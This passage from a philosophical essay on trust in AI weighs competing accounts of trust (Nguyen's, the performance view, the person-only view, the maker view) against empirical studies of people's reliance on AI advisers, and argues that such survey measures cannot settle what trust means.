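Nguyen's view probably fits people's behaviour best. Students relied heavily on an AI adviser before it had any track record, and testers approved dangerous commands more often as a session went on, as we might expect if they had stopped asking whether each one was safe. But boredom could have had much the same effect on the testers. And the graduate students who used AI while doubting its answers did not trust it in Nguyen's sense.

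The performance view describes these students badly, since without feedback they followed an adviser with no successes as readily as one with four. But the view is about when an expectation is justified, so their behavior does not refute it, and the view explains what they were doing wrong. The person-only view has some support from the financial market, where people feared betrayal only by other people. The maker view is hard to assess because few of these studies asked participants what they thought of the company behind the AI.

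Such studies cannot settle what trust is, because researchers have to choose a meaning before they can measure anything. Jones and colleagues often use "trust" to mean adopting an adviser's answer, which philosophers would call reliance. Zhou and colleagues averaged 11 questions, including whether AI assistants are effective, whether they are honest, whether they care about the user's well-being and whether the user would act on their advice. Baier would be most interested in the answer about well-being, and a defender of the performance view in the answer about effectiveness. Neither could recover that answer from the average, since someone who considered AI highly competent but incapable of caring about her would get a middling score.
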